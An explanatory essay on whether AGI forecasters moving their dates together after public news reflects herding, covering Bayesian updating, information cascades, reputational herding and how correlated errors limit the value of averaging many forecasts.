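# Why simultaneous forecast shifts after public news need not indicate herding

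## What counts as herding when many forecasts change at once?

In economics and finance, herding is the tendency of people who decide separately to end up doing what others do. Economists have looked for it mostly among investors, stock analysts and professional forecasters of inflation, growth or exchange rates, because they leave dated records of their decisions. The question of herding now also comes up for a smaller, newer group, the researchers, writers and forecasting enthusiasts who publish predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

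Suppose a laboratory publishes results showing that its new system finishes research projects that would take a skilled person several weeks. Within a month, most people who publish AGI forecasts move their dates earlier. Five of them had said 2031, 2034, 2036, 2041 and 2050. Now they say 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2048. The case is invented but realistic. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an estimate of how fast progress had become at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, described many people reconsidering their timelines in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said METR's report was the biggest reason their views had changed.

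The five may have changed their forecasts because they saw the same evidence, even if an onlooker suspects them of copying one another. Each read the laboratory's paper, found it impressive, and would have changed their forecast by the same amount without knowing what the others did.

Or the forecasters may have learned from one another. The one who had said 2036 may have had no time to study the result, so she read a careful analysis by the one who had said 2031 and changed her date because the analysis was good.

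Some forecasters may instead have set their own evidence aside. For example, a forecaster might try the new system, find it disappointing, then see that several people she respects have already changed their forecasts and conclude that they probably know better. Economists call a sequence of such decisions an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their private signals because earlier people's choices outweigh them.

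Some forecasters may also have feared standing alone. A forecaster who stays at 2041 while everyone else moves, and turns out to be wrong, looks more foolish than one who is wrong along with the others. Shading a forecast towards others' to protect reputation or pay is reputational herding. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) lists this alongside a simple preference for conformity, which people can have even when their careers are not at stake.

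All of these can operate in the same month, and even in the same person.

### The basic terms

A forecast of AGI is usually a date, often the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. A revision is the change between one forecaster's stated forecasts of the same event at two different times. A forecaster who moves from 2041 to 2036 has made a revision of minus five years. If she moved only because she switched to an easier definition of AGI, the change is not a revision, because the two forecasts are of different events.

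The consensus is the mean or median of a group's forecasts at one date. In the example, the median fell from 2036 to 2033. A forecaster can react only to a consensus that already exists, so the relevant figure for her is the lagged consensus, the last one she could have seen before she published. Dispersion is how far apart a group's forecasts are at one date. All five forecasts moved in the same direction after the result, but the gap between the earliest and latest stayed at nineteen years. Loose discussions of herding often confuse moving in the same direction with moving closer together.

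The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, the same convention that *Herding in the foreign exchange market* (Allayioti and Garratt) uses for currencies. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of 2033 has an error of plus two years. The error can't be computed until AGI arrives.

A public signal is evidence that all forecasters can see, such as a published capability demonstration. A new public signal that moves many forecasts at once is a common information shock. A private signal is evidence or analysis that only one forecaster has, which can include an opinion about public evidence. AGI forecasters outside the laboratories may therefore have private signals without knowing any secret facts. This matters because one might doubt that they have any, and *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) raises the same doubt about people who forecast output and inflation. Bikhchandani and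 Sharma give the example of economic statistics that everyone can read but that the government may have doctored, where each investor's opinion of their quality is known only to her. Similarly, two forecasters can look at the same benchmark score, and one of them may suspect that the test questions had leaked into the training data.

That leaves noise, the differences between forecasters that reflect neither useful private evidence nor attention to others. Temperament or a badly chosen model can produce it. Clements defines noise as the part of a forecast that does nothing to improve its accuracy, measured by squared error. Noise makes forecasts correlate with their errors. Someone whose date is three years too late for no good reason will, other things equal, have an error of minus three years. In Clements's model, the covariance between forecast and error is exactly minus the variance of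 the noise. Giving a private signal its proper weight creates no such correlation.

### Spurious and intentional herding

Economists disagree about how broadly to define herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, use the word for many people taking similar actions at roughly the same time, whatever the reason. By that definition, the five forecasters obviously herded. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, require the similarity to come from interaction between people. They exclude "mere clustering", where one outside factor acts on each person separately.

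Bikhchandani and Sharma offer something closer to a test. An investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but does not invest once she finds that they declined. She also herds if she would not have invested on her own, but does so once she finds that others have. They call herding intentional when people set out to copy others, and spurious when people with similar problems and similar information act alike but would have done so anyway. Their example of spurious herding is a sudden rise in interest rates, after which many investors cut their holdings at once because stocks have become less attractive, not because they saw others sell.

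The same test works for forecasts. What date would the forecaster who went from 2036 to 2033 have published if she had seen the laboratory's result but nobody else's forecast? If the answer is 2033, the others had no influence on her. If it is 2035, two of the three years came from other people's forecasts. We can't observe what she would have published, and she may not know it herself.

Bikhchandani and Sharma describe spurious herding as efficient, while intentional herding need not be. That seems right if people read the shared evidence correctly, but they may not. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) complained that people were updating too quickly after METR's report. Tadepalli argued that the report dealt with the automation of AI research and gave no evidence on whether such automation would lead to superintelligence. If that is correct, any number of forecasters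 could have made the same mistake without copying one another, because forecasting independently doesn't stop people from misreading the same evidence in the same way.

### Learning from others and leaning on them too much

The test is also too broad, because it includes everyone who was influenced by others, even those with good reason to be. Other people's behaviour carries information. Hirshleifer and Teoh point out that if a friend is running away at full speed, it may be wise to run before the tiger comes into view. A forecaster who refused on principle to learn from other forecasters would be ignoring evidence.

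A narrower definition of herding is more useful here. Forecasters herd when they move their stated forecasts towards other people's by more than their own evidence and the information in those other forecasts justify. This is close to the definition used by Clements, who asks whether forecasters put too much weight on others' views and so become less accurate. The opposite fault, exaggerating one's difference from the consensus, is called anti-herding.

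Suppose Mira, Tom and Ines study the laboratory's result separately and with equal skill. On their own, they would forecast 2030, 2036 and 2039. Mira publishes first and says 2030. Tom reads her forecast, gives it the same weight as his own view, and says 2033. Ines realises that Tom's forecast already includes Mira's, so she gives it two thirds of the weight and her own view one third, and says 2035. Although she has moved four years towards the others, she has not herded, because 2035 is the average of the three private views and the best estimate available from them.

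Suppose she treats Mira's and Tom's forecasts as independent and averages all three figures to get 2034. She has counted Mira twice, and so has herded by one year by mistake. Or suppose she works out that 2035 is right but publishes 2032 because she fears looking eccentric. She has then herded by three years. In every version she moves towards the others, and an observer who sees only the published dates can't tell which version happened.

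Under this definition, people in an information cascade are not herding, because they weigh everything correctly given what they can see. But their private evidence is wasted, and most economists would call the outcome a herd.

Even when forecasters learn perfectly from each other's forecasts, the group's average becomes less accurate. The three published dates, 2030, 2033 and 2035, average a little under 2033. If the three had published without seeing each other's forecasts, the average would have been 2035. Mira's view went into all three forecasts and Ines's into only one, so Mira's private view carries 61% of the weight in the published average and Ines's 11%. Da and Huang (2015), in a draft of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, each forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's own signal and the consensus of the forecasts before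 it. Any positive weight on that consensus makes the individual forecast more accurate on average than the private signal alone, and makes the final consensus less accurate than a simple average of everyone's signals.

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used unusually good data from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Estimize recorded which users had opened the page showing other people's forecasts before entering their own. The published version of the paper examined 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. Users who had seen others' forecasts put less weight on their private information, which made their own forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate.

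The people who look at the page may have little to contribute. To address this possibility, Da and Huang worked with the site to hide the page from randomly chosen users, ask them for a blind forecast, and then restore the page and let them revise. In a pilot with thirteen stocks, the average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised forecast for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The sample was small, but a second comparison, which matched blind forecasts with ordinary ones made at about the same time, also favored the blind forecasts. The site switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

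Da and Huang call what they found herding, but they estimate that users on average gave their private signals more weight than a strict Bayesian would. Under the narrow definition, these users were not herding, although seeing others' forecasts still made the consensus less accurate.

### Why the cause matters to a reader

When five forecasters all move their dates earlier, how far a reader should move her own depends on how they reached the new dates. If they never looked at one another's forecasts, she has five separate judgements of one piece of news, and if she has already taken the laboratory's result into account, only the judgements are new to her. If four of them followed the fifth, she has one independent judgement, and the other four forecasts are worth something if those forecasters checked the reasoning and very little if they didn't. If some still privately expect later dates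 but shaded their forecasts earlier for appearances, the published figures leave out evidence she would want.

Jegadeesh and Kim make a similar distinction for investors. When other people's actions contain new information, a rational investor should update on them. When people act out of a wish to imitate, they can push prices away from what the underlying businesses are worth. Even then, an imitator's forecast does no harm as long as the reader knows about the incentive to imitate and corrects for it.

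The researcher can't tell from the shift alone, because she would expect a joint shift under any of these explanations. Suppose she starts with even odds on whether AGI forecasters mostly judge for themselves or mostly copy, and thinks that after a result this striking, most forecasts would move together with probability 90% if forecasters judge for themselves and 95% if they copy. After seeing the shift, she should put the chance of copying at about 51%. These figures are made up, but others would give a similar answer as long as the result was strong enough to move most independent forecasters. If everybody moved in a month when nothing had happened, that would be stronger evidence of copying. Even then, Hirshleifer and Teoh would urge caution, since forecasters may be responding to information the researcher has missed.

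In 2000 the economist Ivo Welch reported that stock analysts were more likely to revise their recommendations towards the prior consensus than away from it. But Jegadeesh and Kim quote him as saying that, without access to the underlying flow of information, he could not tell whether the influence of recent revisions was a common response to news or direct imitation. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that separating the two "may even be impossible".

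That is probably too pessimistic as a general conclusion. Guo, Holmes and Altanlar (2020), in *Is Herding Spurious or Intentional?*, used institutional investors' shareholdings from 1993 to 2015 to study how their herding responded to analysts' recommendation changes and market sentiment, and concluded that it was spurious. They could do so because they had something to compare the joint movement with. Bikhchandani and Sharma themselves similarly recommend allowing for the effect of public news first, then looking for copying only in the common movement that remains. For AGI forecasts, that means working out how much joint movement the news would have produced on its own.

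## How closely would forecasters move together if none of them saw the others?

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and none of them sees the others' forecasts. A laboratory then publishes a demonstration that would lead someone with no earlier opinion to expect AGI in 2035. How far should each forecaster's date move?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a simple answer if the uncertainty in both the old forecast and the new evidence follows a normal distribution. The best new forecast is then an average of the two, with weights in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. Write mᵢ for a forecaster's earlier date, s for the date the public signal suggests by itself, and w for the signal's share of the total precision. The new forecast is (1 − w)mᵢ + ws, so the revision is

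w(s − mᵢ).

If a forecaster thinks her earlier date and the demonstration each have a standard deviation of ten years, w is 0.5. If she thinks the demonstration has a standard deviation of five years, it has four times the precision of her earlier date, and w is 0.8.

Suppose all three use w = 0.5. Their forecasts move 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 years earlier, to 2037.5, 2042.5 and 2047.5. The mean moves from 2050 to 2042.5, which is w times its original distance from the signal. The gap between any two forecasters is multiplied by 1 − w, so the earliest and latest forecasts are now ten years apart instead of twenty.

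Forecasters who have never heard of one another can move in the same direction and closer together. The forecaster at 2060 moves furthest, so an onlooker could easily think that the group had influenced its outlier. Regressions of revisions on distance from the consensus can wrongly suggest herding for the same reason.

The formula is only a rough guide, because AGI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates and different forecasters will give the same result different weights. In the earlier example with five forecasters, the forecaster at 2050 moved by two years and the one at 2041 moved by five. If both had read the result the same way and given it equal weight, the one at 2050 would have moved more.

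Forecasters may also give public news less weight than they should. Adam, Kuang and Xie, in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economic forecasters. They split each revision into a part due to public information and a remainder, and found that forecasters stayed too close to their earlier beliefs for every variable and at every horizon. If AGI forecasters underreact in the same way, the formula overestimates how far they will move on their own, and a shift of the predicted size could still include some copying.

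### Copying one another and copying a leader

Suppose there was no demonstration, but the three forecasters see one another's dates and each moves halfway to the group mean of 2050. They end up at 2045, 2050 and 2055. The spread halves, as it did after the demonstration, but the mean stays at 2050.

Or suppose a famous forecaster outside the group says 2035, and each of the three moves halfway to that date without looking at any evidence. They end up at 2037.5, 2042.5 and 2047.5, the same dates the demonstration would have led them to, because the famous forecaster's date replaces s in the formula. No statistic computed from the three forecasts before and after can distinguish the two cases.

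| What happens | Forecaster at 2040 | Forecaster at 2050 | Forecaster at 2060 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News suggests 2035 | 2037.5 | 2042.5 | 2047.5 | 2042.5 |
| Each moves halfway to the group mean | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 | 2050 |
| Each moves halfway to a leader at 2035 | 2037.5 | 2042.5 | 2047.5 | 2042.5 |
| News suggests 2035, then each moves halfway to the new mean | 2040 | 2042.5 | 2045 | 2042.5 |

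Forecasters who imitate each other equally can't move their average, because those with early dates move later by as much as those with late dates move earlier. If a group's mean has fallen by seven years, something else must have happened, whether news, a leader or unequal imitation. For example, if only the forecaster at 2060 feels out of place and moves halfway to the group mean, her forecast becomes 2055 and the mean falls to about 2048.3, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The leader can also be a member of the group. If the forecaster at 2040 stays put and the other two move halfway towards that date, the mean falls to 2045.

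Following a leader who has studied the evidence more carefully need not be herding in the sense used here.

The last row of the table shows the combined effect of news and mutual imitation. The mean moves as far as it would from the news alone, but the spread shrinks more. A researcher who knew that the demonstration suggested 2035 and deserved a weight of 0.5 could therefore spot the extra convergence. Without that knowledge, she could explain the same three forecasts just as well by a different piece of news alone, one that suggested 2040 and deserved a weight of 0.75. She needs an estimate of how strong the evidence was that doesn't come from the forecasts.

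### Private news

Forecasters also learn things separately between surveys. One builds a new model of AI progress, another talks to an engineer, and a third finds a mistake in an old spreadsheet. Suppose public news moves everybody's date by the same amount each quarter, with a standard deviation of four years. Suppose also that each forecaster's private news moves her date by an additional amount, independent of the others', with a standard deviation of two years. The variance of each revision is 16 + 4 = 20, of which any two forecasters share 16, so their revisions have a correlation of 16/20, or 0.8.

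If revisions are normally distributed with a mean of zero, five such forecasters who never communicate will all move in the same direction in about 58% of quarters. With only private news, they would do so in about 6%.

The correlation also depends on how much public news arrives in the quarter. If the standard deviation of the common part falls to one year and that of the private part stays at two, the correlation falls to 0.2. Someone who saw the correlation rise from 0.2 in a quiet year to 0.8 in a busy one could conclude that forecasters had begun to copy each other, even though only the amount of public news had changed.

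### When the same news should drive forecasters apart

So far all three forecasters have interpreted the demonstration the same way. If they also give it the same weight, their forecasts must move closer together and stay in the same order, and nobody who forecast a date after 2035 can move to a later one.

Kandel and Pearson (1995) tested the assumption that forecasters interpret news identically, using brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts, and found that the revisions seemed inconsistent with it. If forecasters interpret the news differently, each has her own value of s. Suppose the forecaster at 2040 accepts that the demonstration suggests 2035, while the forecaster at 2060 believes that the laboratory chose tasks that suit its system and that the result would otherwise suggest 2070. With w still at 0.5, they move to 2037.5 and 2065. The same news has widened the gap between them from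 20 years to 27.5.

Rational forecasters can disagree more after seeing the same news. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) showed that Bayesians who are uncertain and disagree about the bias in a public signal can move apart after seeing it, and that long exposure to such signals can sometimes take them further from the truth. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) starts from earlier results in which people with different initial beliefs come to agree after enough shared evidence, as long as they are certain how to interpret it. AGI forecasters are often far from certain. For instance, they disagree about whether benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work and how far to trust a company's account of its own model.

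Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, divided economic forecasters' disagreement into differences in initial beliefs, in the weight they gave those beliefs, and in how they interpreted public information. Initial beliefs explained nearly all of the disagreement two years before the outcome, but only 30% as the outcome came closer. AGI forecasts look much further ahead than two years, so most of the disagreement among them may also come from initial beliefs. That would make common movement after news more likely, though economists have far more experience interpreting a GDP release than anyone has interpreting a new kind of AI system.

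Forecasters may also take in the same news at different times. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, a study of another survey of professional forecasters, attributes the persistence of their disagreement partly to differences in attentiveness. A forecaster who updates in March on a result from January seems to be following those who updated in January, even if she has read none of their forecasts.

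Forecasters who work separately should move together most reliably when the news is clear and they trust the source. If they all move the same way on ambiguous news, copying becomes somewhat more plausible, but they may also have learned to interpret news in the same way through similar training.

### Large errors and small disagreements

In *Experts' earning forecasts*, the physicists Guedj and Bouchaud thought they had found a sign of herding that didn't require measuring the news. They collected analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004 for 1,663 companies in the United States and more than a thousand in Europe and Japan. On average, the analysts' mean forecast missed actual earnings by three to ten times as much as their forecasts differed from one another.

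Guedj and Bouchaud divided the forecast error by the dispersion and called the result the herding ratio. They put it at about 7 for the companies in their EU sample, 10 for those in the S&P index of large American companies, 20 for Britain and Japan, and 40 for all the American companies. They argued that the ratio would be about 1 if analysts were rational, and that a gap this large "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism". They rejected the objection that analysts agree because they have the same information, arguing that the forecasts were too inaccurate for that information to have been good enough to produce so much agreement.

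People who share the same poor information will agree closely and be wrong together. Suppose ten AGI forecasters work in separate rooms and publish dates that average 2033, with a standard deviation of two years. Then a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips, and AGI arrives in 2053. Their mean is wrong by twenty years, ten times the standard deviation, although none of them copied anyone. The war shifted every forecaster's error by the same twenty years, so it didn't change the differences between the forecasts.

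*Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) models analysts who each combine public information with a private signal, without copying one another. Let C be the uncertainty that all the analysts share, D the expected dispersion of their forecasts (measured as a variance) and N the number of analysts. One analyst's expected squared error is C + D on average, while the mean forecast's is C + D/N, because averaging removes most of the private errors but none of the shared uncertainty. The square of the herding ratio is therefore roughly C/D + 1/N, which can be arbitrarily large if C is large enough.

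The same algebra shows that 1 is an odd benchmark. If eleven analysts made fully independent errors, C would be zero and the ratio would be about 0.3. Independent forecasters would have an expected ratio of 1 if it were calculated with the typical error of an individual forecast instead of the error of the mean, as Gualdi and De Martino (2009) did in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* They state openly that their benchmark assumes forecasters who are "independent and fully heterogeneous" in their information and ability, but analysts who read the same company accounts don't meet that assumption.

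Still, a ratio of 10 requires C to be about a hundred times D. Barron and colleagues cite Donal Byard's estimate that private information supplied 20% of the precision of analysts' information a year before an annual earnings announcement, and 56% just before it. In their model, those shares imply ratios of about 2 and a little under 1. So Guedj and Bouchaud's much larger figures need some explanation.

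Copying is one possibility, but Guedj and Bouchaud's results also suggest others. Errors for different companies tended to occur together within industries. Large correlated errors appeared in finance, communications, industrial companies and cyclical consumer goods, while errors for makers of food, drink and other steady sellers seemed unrelated to the rest. Economic shocks would produce that pattern, since a recession hurts carmakers more than brewers. A year ahead, assuming that earnings would stay the same did about as well as the analysts' forecasts, which suggests that the earnings were hard for anyone to predict. The method may also exaggerate the ratio of errors to dispersion. Guedj and Bouchaud squared the errors before averaging them across companies, which gives a few very large errors heavy weight, and then compared the result with an average of the dispersions.

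Two later models made Guedj and Bouchaud's inference of herding look stronger than it was. In Curty and Marsili's *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, each forecaster either looks for private information or adopts the view of a small sample of peers. When nearly all of them copy their peers, the ratio reaches 5 to 10, which Curty and Marsili said fully supported Guedj and Bouchaud's conclusion. Gualdi and De Martino obtained a ratio of about 5 from a similar model. But both models have independent private signals and no public news, so only copying could have raised the ratio that far. The models show that herding could produce the pattern Guedj and Bouchaud found, and Barron and colleagues show that shared information could too.

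Barron and colleagues' formulas don't rule out herding either. When forecasters copy each other, their forecasts become less dispersed and their errors more alike, so herding would look like an increase in shared uncertainty. Barron and colleagues call the effect of herding on their measures an open issue.

### The mean gives too much weight to public evidence

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) proved in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that the mean forecast gives too much weight to the information analysts share, relative to their private information. The mean therefore isn't the best summary of what forecasters know, even if they copy nobody and use Bayes' rule perfectly.

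The three AGI forecasters show why. Suppose their original dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 came from independent private analyses, each as precise as the demonstration. Each forecaster knows only her own analysis and the demonstration, and rightly gives them equal weight. The mean of the new forecasts is 2042.5. Someone who saw all three analyses and the demonstration, which points to 2035, would weight the four equally and forecast 2046.25. The demonstration therefore gets half the weight in the mean when it should get a quarter. With a hundred forecasters, it should get about 1% but would still get half.

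So the average can overreact to public news even when no individual does. In the example, the average moved 7.5 years, twice as far as the combined evidence justified. Unlike the problem Da and Huang found on Estimize, this one arises even when forecasters have seen only the news and not each other's forecasts.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to add a positive multiple of the mean's latest change to the current mean. Suppose the three forecasters had begun with only the demonstration, so all said 2035, and had then done their private analyses. The mean would have risen from 2035 to 2042.5, and adding half of that change would give 2046.25, the right answer. Extending the movement makes sense because the private analyses moved the mean in the right direction but not far enough.

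After a common information shock, the same remedy would make the average forecast worse. If the forecasters did their private analyses before the demonstration, the mean fell from 2050 to 2042.5, and adding half of the change again would move it to 2038.75. Reaching 2046.25 requires undoing half of the change instead. A reader who sees the average AGI date fall after a striking public result should therefore be careful about projecting a further fall, even if she is sure that nobody copied.

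Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives a somewhat different account of the problem, in which the mean represents shared information correctly but dilutes each person's private information. For example, if one doctor examines a patient's MRI scan, another examines only the blood test, and each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy, any average of the two is 90%. The two reports together justify more confidence than that. If the patient was as likely to be ill as healthy beforehand, and the tests are independent, the right figure is almost 99%. If both doctors had looked at the same scan, 90% would have been about right. Both accounts imply that averaging gives private evidence too little weight relative to shared evidence.

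The practical effect seems modest, at least in economics. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found the predicted excess weight on older public information in growth forecasts from many countries, and that irrational individual forecasts were not the cause. A simple adjustment reduced forecast errors by 5%.

### How much a hundred forecasts are worth

Shared evidence also limits what a reader gains from a larger group. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, the variance of each one's error is σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. With independent errors, the variance for a group of k would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

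k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this kind of equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If r is 0.8, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to 100/80.2, or about 1.25, independent ones, and five are equivalent to 1.19. Adding more forecasters cannot raise this number above 1/r, which here is 1.25.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the errors of US professional forecasters predicting economic growth up to a year ahead, so a correlation of 0.8 isn't extreme. For inflation, they estimated correlations of 0.58 to 0.65. For growth in the next quarter, averaging five forecasts reduced the expected squared error by 16% compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen reduced it by about 18%. For inflation, the reductions were 34%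 and 39%. Real forecasters' errors aren't all equally correlated, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still gives the correct expected squared error for a randomly chosen group of any size when it uses average variances and covariances.

The formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, which is easy to confuse with other correlations. The 0.8 in the example with private news was a correlation between revisions. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected correlations between experts' judgements of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. These are not error correlations either, because judgements can also correlate when the experts are all right. In one study the paper describes, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine received the same five facts about advertising and forecast how many pages the magazine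 would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In Broomell and Budescu's model, such correlations can arise without imitation. Judges agree more when the clues they see are closely related and when they weight them similarly, and less when their judgements are noisy.

A low effective number is therefore no evidence of herding. It can't even show that forecasters had the same evidence when they made their forecasts, because an unforeseeable event also makes their errors correlate. For AGI forecasters r is still unknown, so 1.25 is only an illustration. But even if r were only 0.1, a hundred forecasts would be worth only about nine independent ones.

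Adding a forecaster whose errors differ from the others' can therefore help more than adding several who make similar errors. Broomell and Budescu credit Hogarth with a similar result from 1978, that choosing new experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than choosing the most accurate individuals. Two forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 1.67 independent ones, which is more than a hundred forecasters are worth when their errors correlate at 0.8.

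## When do forecasters copy one another, and what traces does copying leave?

In the early 1990s, economists worked out how information cascades and reputational herding can arise among intelligent people, even if they have no desire to conform. The two kinds of copying leave somewhat different traces.

### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each can see what the earlier people chose, but not their evidence. The model also fits forecasters who must publicly answer yes or no, one after another, when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2035. In this example, the two answers are equally likely at the start, and each forecaster has an independent private signal that is right 70% of the time. The true answer, unknown to the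 forecasters, is yes.

Nadia speaks first. She has nothing but her own signal, so she says yes with probability 70%.

Omar speaks second. If his signal agrees with what she said, he repeats her answer. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both say yes is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5%. The chance that both say no is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree.

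Petra speaks third. If Nadia and Omar both said yes, she says yes even if her own signal is no. Nadia must have had a yes signal and Omar probably did, so Petra still thinks yes is about 57% likely. If they both said no, she says no for the same reason. In either case she is in a cascade. Karl, who comes next, knows that Petra would have given the same answer with either signal, so he learns nothing from her. He faces the same problem and gives the same answer, as does everyone after him. If Nadia and Omar disagreed, their answers cancel out and Petra follows her own signal, as if she were first.

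A cascade usually forms quickly. The chance that none has started is about 4% after four people and 0.04% after ten. Each fresh start has a 0.195 chance of producing a wrong cascade and a 0.595 chance of producing a correct one, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%.

That figure depends partly on the coin toss. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the field, assumes instead that a person who finds the two answers equally likely follows her own signal. Omar's answer then always reveals his signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 15.5%.

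If the forecasters had all relied on the same report, which was right 70% of the time, and had no other evidence, they would have agreed immediately and all been wrong 30% of the time. A cascade is only a little more reliable than a single shared signal, even if a thousand people have joined it. If eleven forecasters with independent signals answered without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Still, each later forecaster in the cascade is more likely to be right than if she had relied on her own signal.

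Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion, using an example about two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Of a hundred people, ninety-nine have signals that favor B, but the one whose signal favors A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first's, so she relies on the initial odds and goes to A too, as do the other ninety-eight.

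If the signals in Banerjee's example are right 70% of the time, the group ends up at the wrong restaurant about 24% of the time, nearly the same as with Omar's coin. The group goes wrong about 11% of the time when A is better but about 38% of the time when B is better, because a single choice of A is enough to start a herd, while it takes two choices of B in a row. Similarly, forecasters who start out thinking that AGI by 2035 is very slightly unlikely would need more persuading to say yes than to say no.

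The first speaker's accuracy also matters. If Nadia's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Omar defers to her, everyone follows, and the group is right 71% of the time. If her signal is right only 69% of the time, Omar trusts his own when they conflict. Later forecasters then have evidence from at least two people, and the eventual cascade is right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that everyone after the second person is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest instead of slightly more. A well-known forecaster who always publishes first could therefore make later forecasters less accurate by being slightly better than they are.

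### Why a published date is harder to copy blindly

Karl learns nothing from Petra's answer because she can give only two answers. If the forecasters published probabilities instead, Nadia would say 70% after a yes signal. Omar would then say 84% after a yes signal or 50% after a no. If he said 84%, Petra would say 93% after a yes signal or 70% after a no. Karl could work out everyone's signal from the published numbers, and the cascade would never start.

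In 1993 the economist In Ho Lee worked out when a group can settle on a wrong choice, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey. Lee considered people with binary signals who want to minimise their squared error. If they have only a finite list of choices, they can settle on a wrong one. If they can choose any number in a continuous range that includes their best estimate, each person's choice normally reveals her signal, and the group eventually learns the truth. Banerjee gives an example with numerical estimates, which is closer to forecasting when AGI will arrive. People take turns guessing the mean of a normal distribution, and each sees one private draw from it and all the earlier guesses. Their guesses almost always converge on the true mean.

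People who publish a median year or a probability are therefore unlikely to form a cascade in the strict sense. Cascades are more plausible when people choose publicly among a few positions, such as whether to sign a statement or whether to call AGI this decade a realistic prospect. A person could join a cascade on whether AGI this decade is realistic while her published median still responded to her own evidence.

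Published numbers can also hide evidence, particularly if forecasters round them. Suppose twenty forecasters have published, their private dates average 2034.1, and the next forecaster gives her own date the same weight as each of theirs. If her date is four years later than the average, her best estimate moves by 4/21 of a year, or about ten weeks, and still rounds to 2034. Her date would have to be more than 8.4 years later than the average, or more than 12.6 years earlier, to change the year she publishes. Most private views would therefore not show in the published year, though this isn't quite a cascade, because an extreme view would.

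A limited scale has a similar effect. In an example from the 2021 survey, people estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 but can't report anything above 0.75. Everyone whose estimate is higher reports 0.75, and a cascade can form at that value. A questionnaire whose earliest option is "before 2030" could likewise produce a cascade among forecasters who expect AGI very soon.

Herding also depends on what is rewarded. In Banerjee's main model, people choose from a continuous range, but only one point in it brings any reward. Herds form even though people can make small adjustments, because moving only part of the way towards their own signal gains them nothing. AGI forecasters mostly want to be close to the right date, so the example with numerical guesses seems a better guide to their forecasts.

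To work out Petra's signal from her 70%, Karl must also know which forecasts she had seen and how much weight she gave them, but AGI forecasters rarely publish this. Many do explain their reasoning, which may guard against copying better than the number itself, because readers can then respond to the evidence directly. In the version of the model where people see all earlier signals as well as choices, a long enough run of contrary signals always changes the group's behaviour.

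### How public news breaks a cascade

After Nadia and Omar have both said yes, an onlooker who knows how the model works should think yes is about 75% likely. Her estimate should stay the same after a thousand more people say yes, even though the crowd then looks far more convinced than it is.

A small piece of public news can therefore end the copying. Suppose a public report points against AGI by 2035, and such reports are right 65% of the time, less often than any one forecaster's signal. The report lowers the probability of yes from 75% to 62%. The next forecaster then uses her own evidence again. She says yes if her signal is yes and no if it is no, because a no signal would lower the probability further, to 41%.

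With these numbers, any contrary public report that is right more than about 57% of the time breaks the cascade. If it is right more than about 88% of the time, everyone switches to no at once, whatever their private signals. Between those two levels, forecasters disagree briefly. After the 65% report, the old cascade resumes immediately if the first forecaster says yes, and a new one starts once two forecasters in a row say no. If the true answer is no, the report eventually leads to a correct cascade about 62% of the time.

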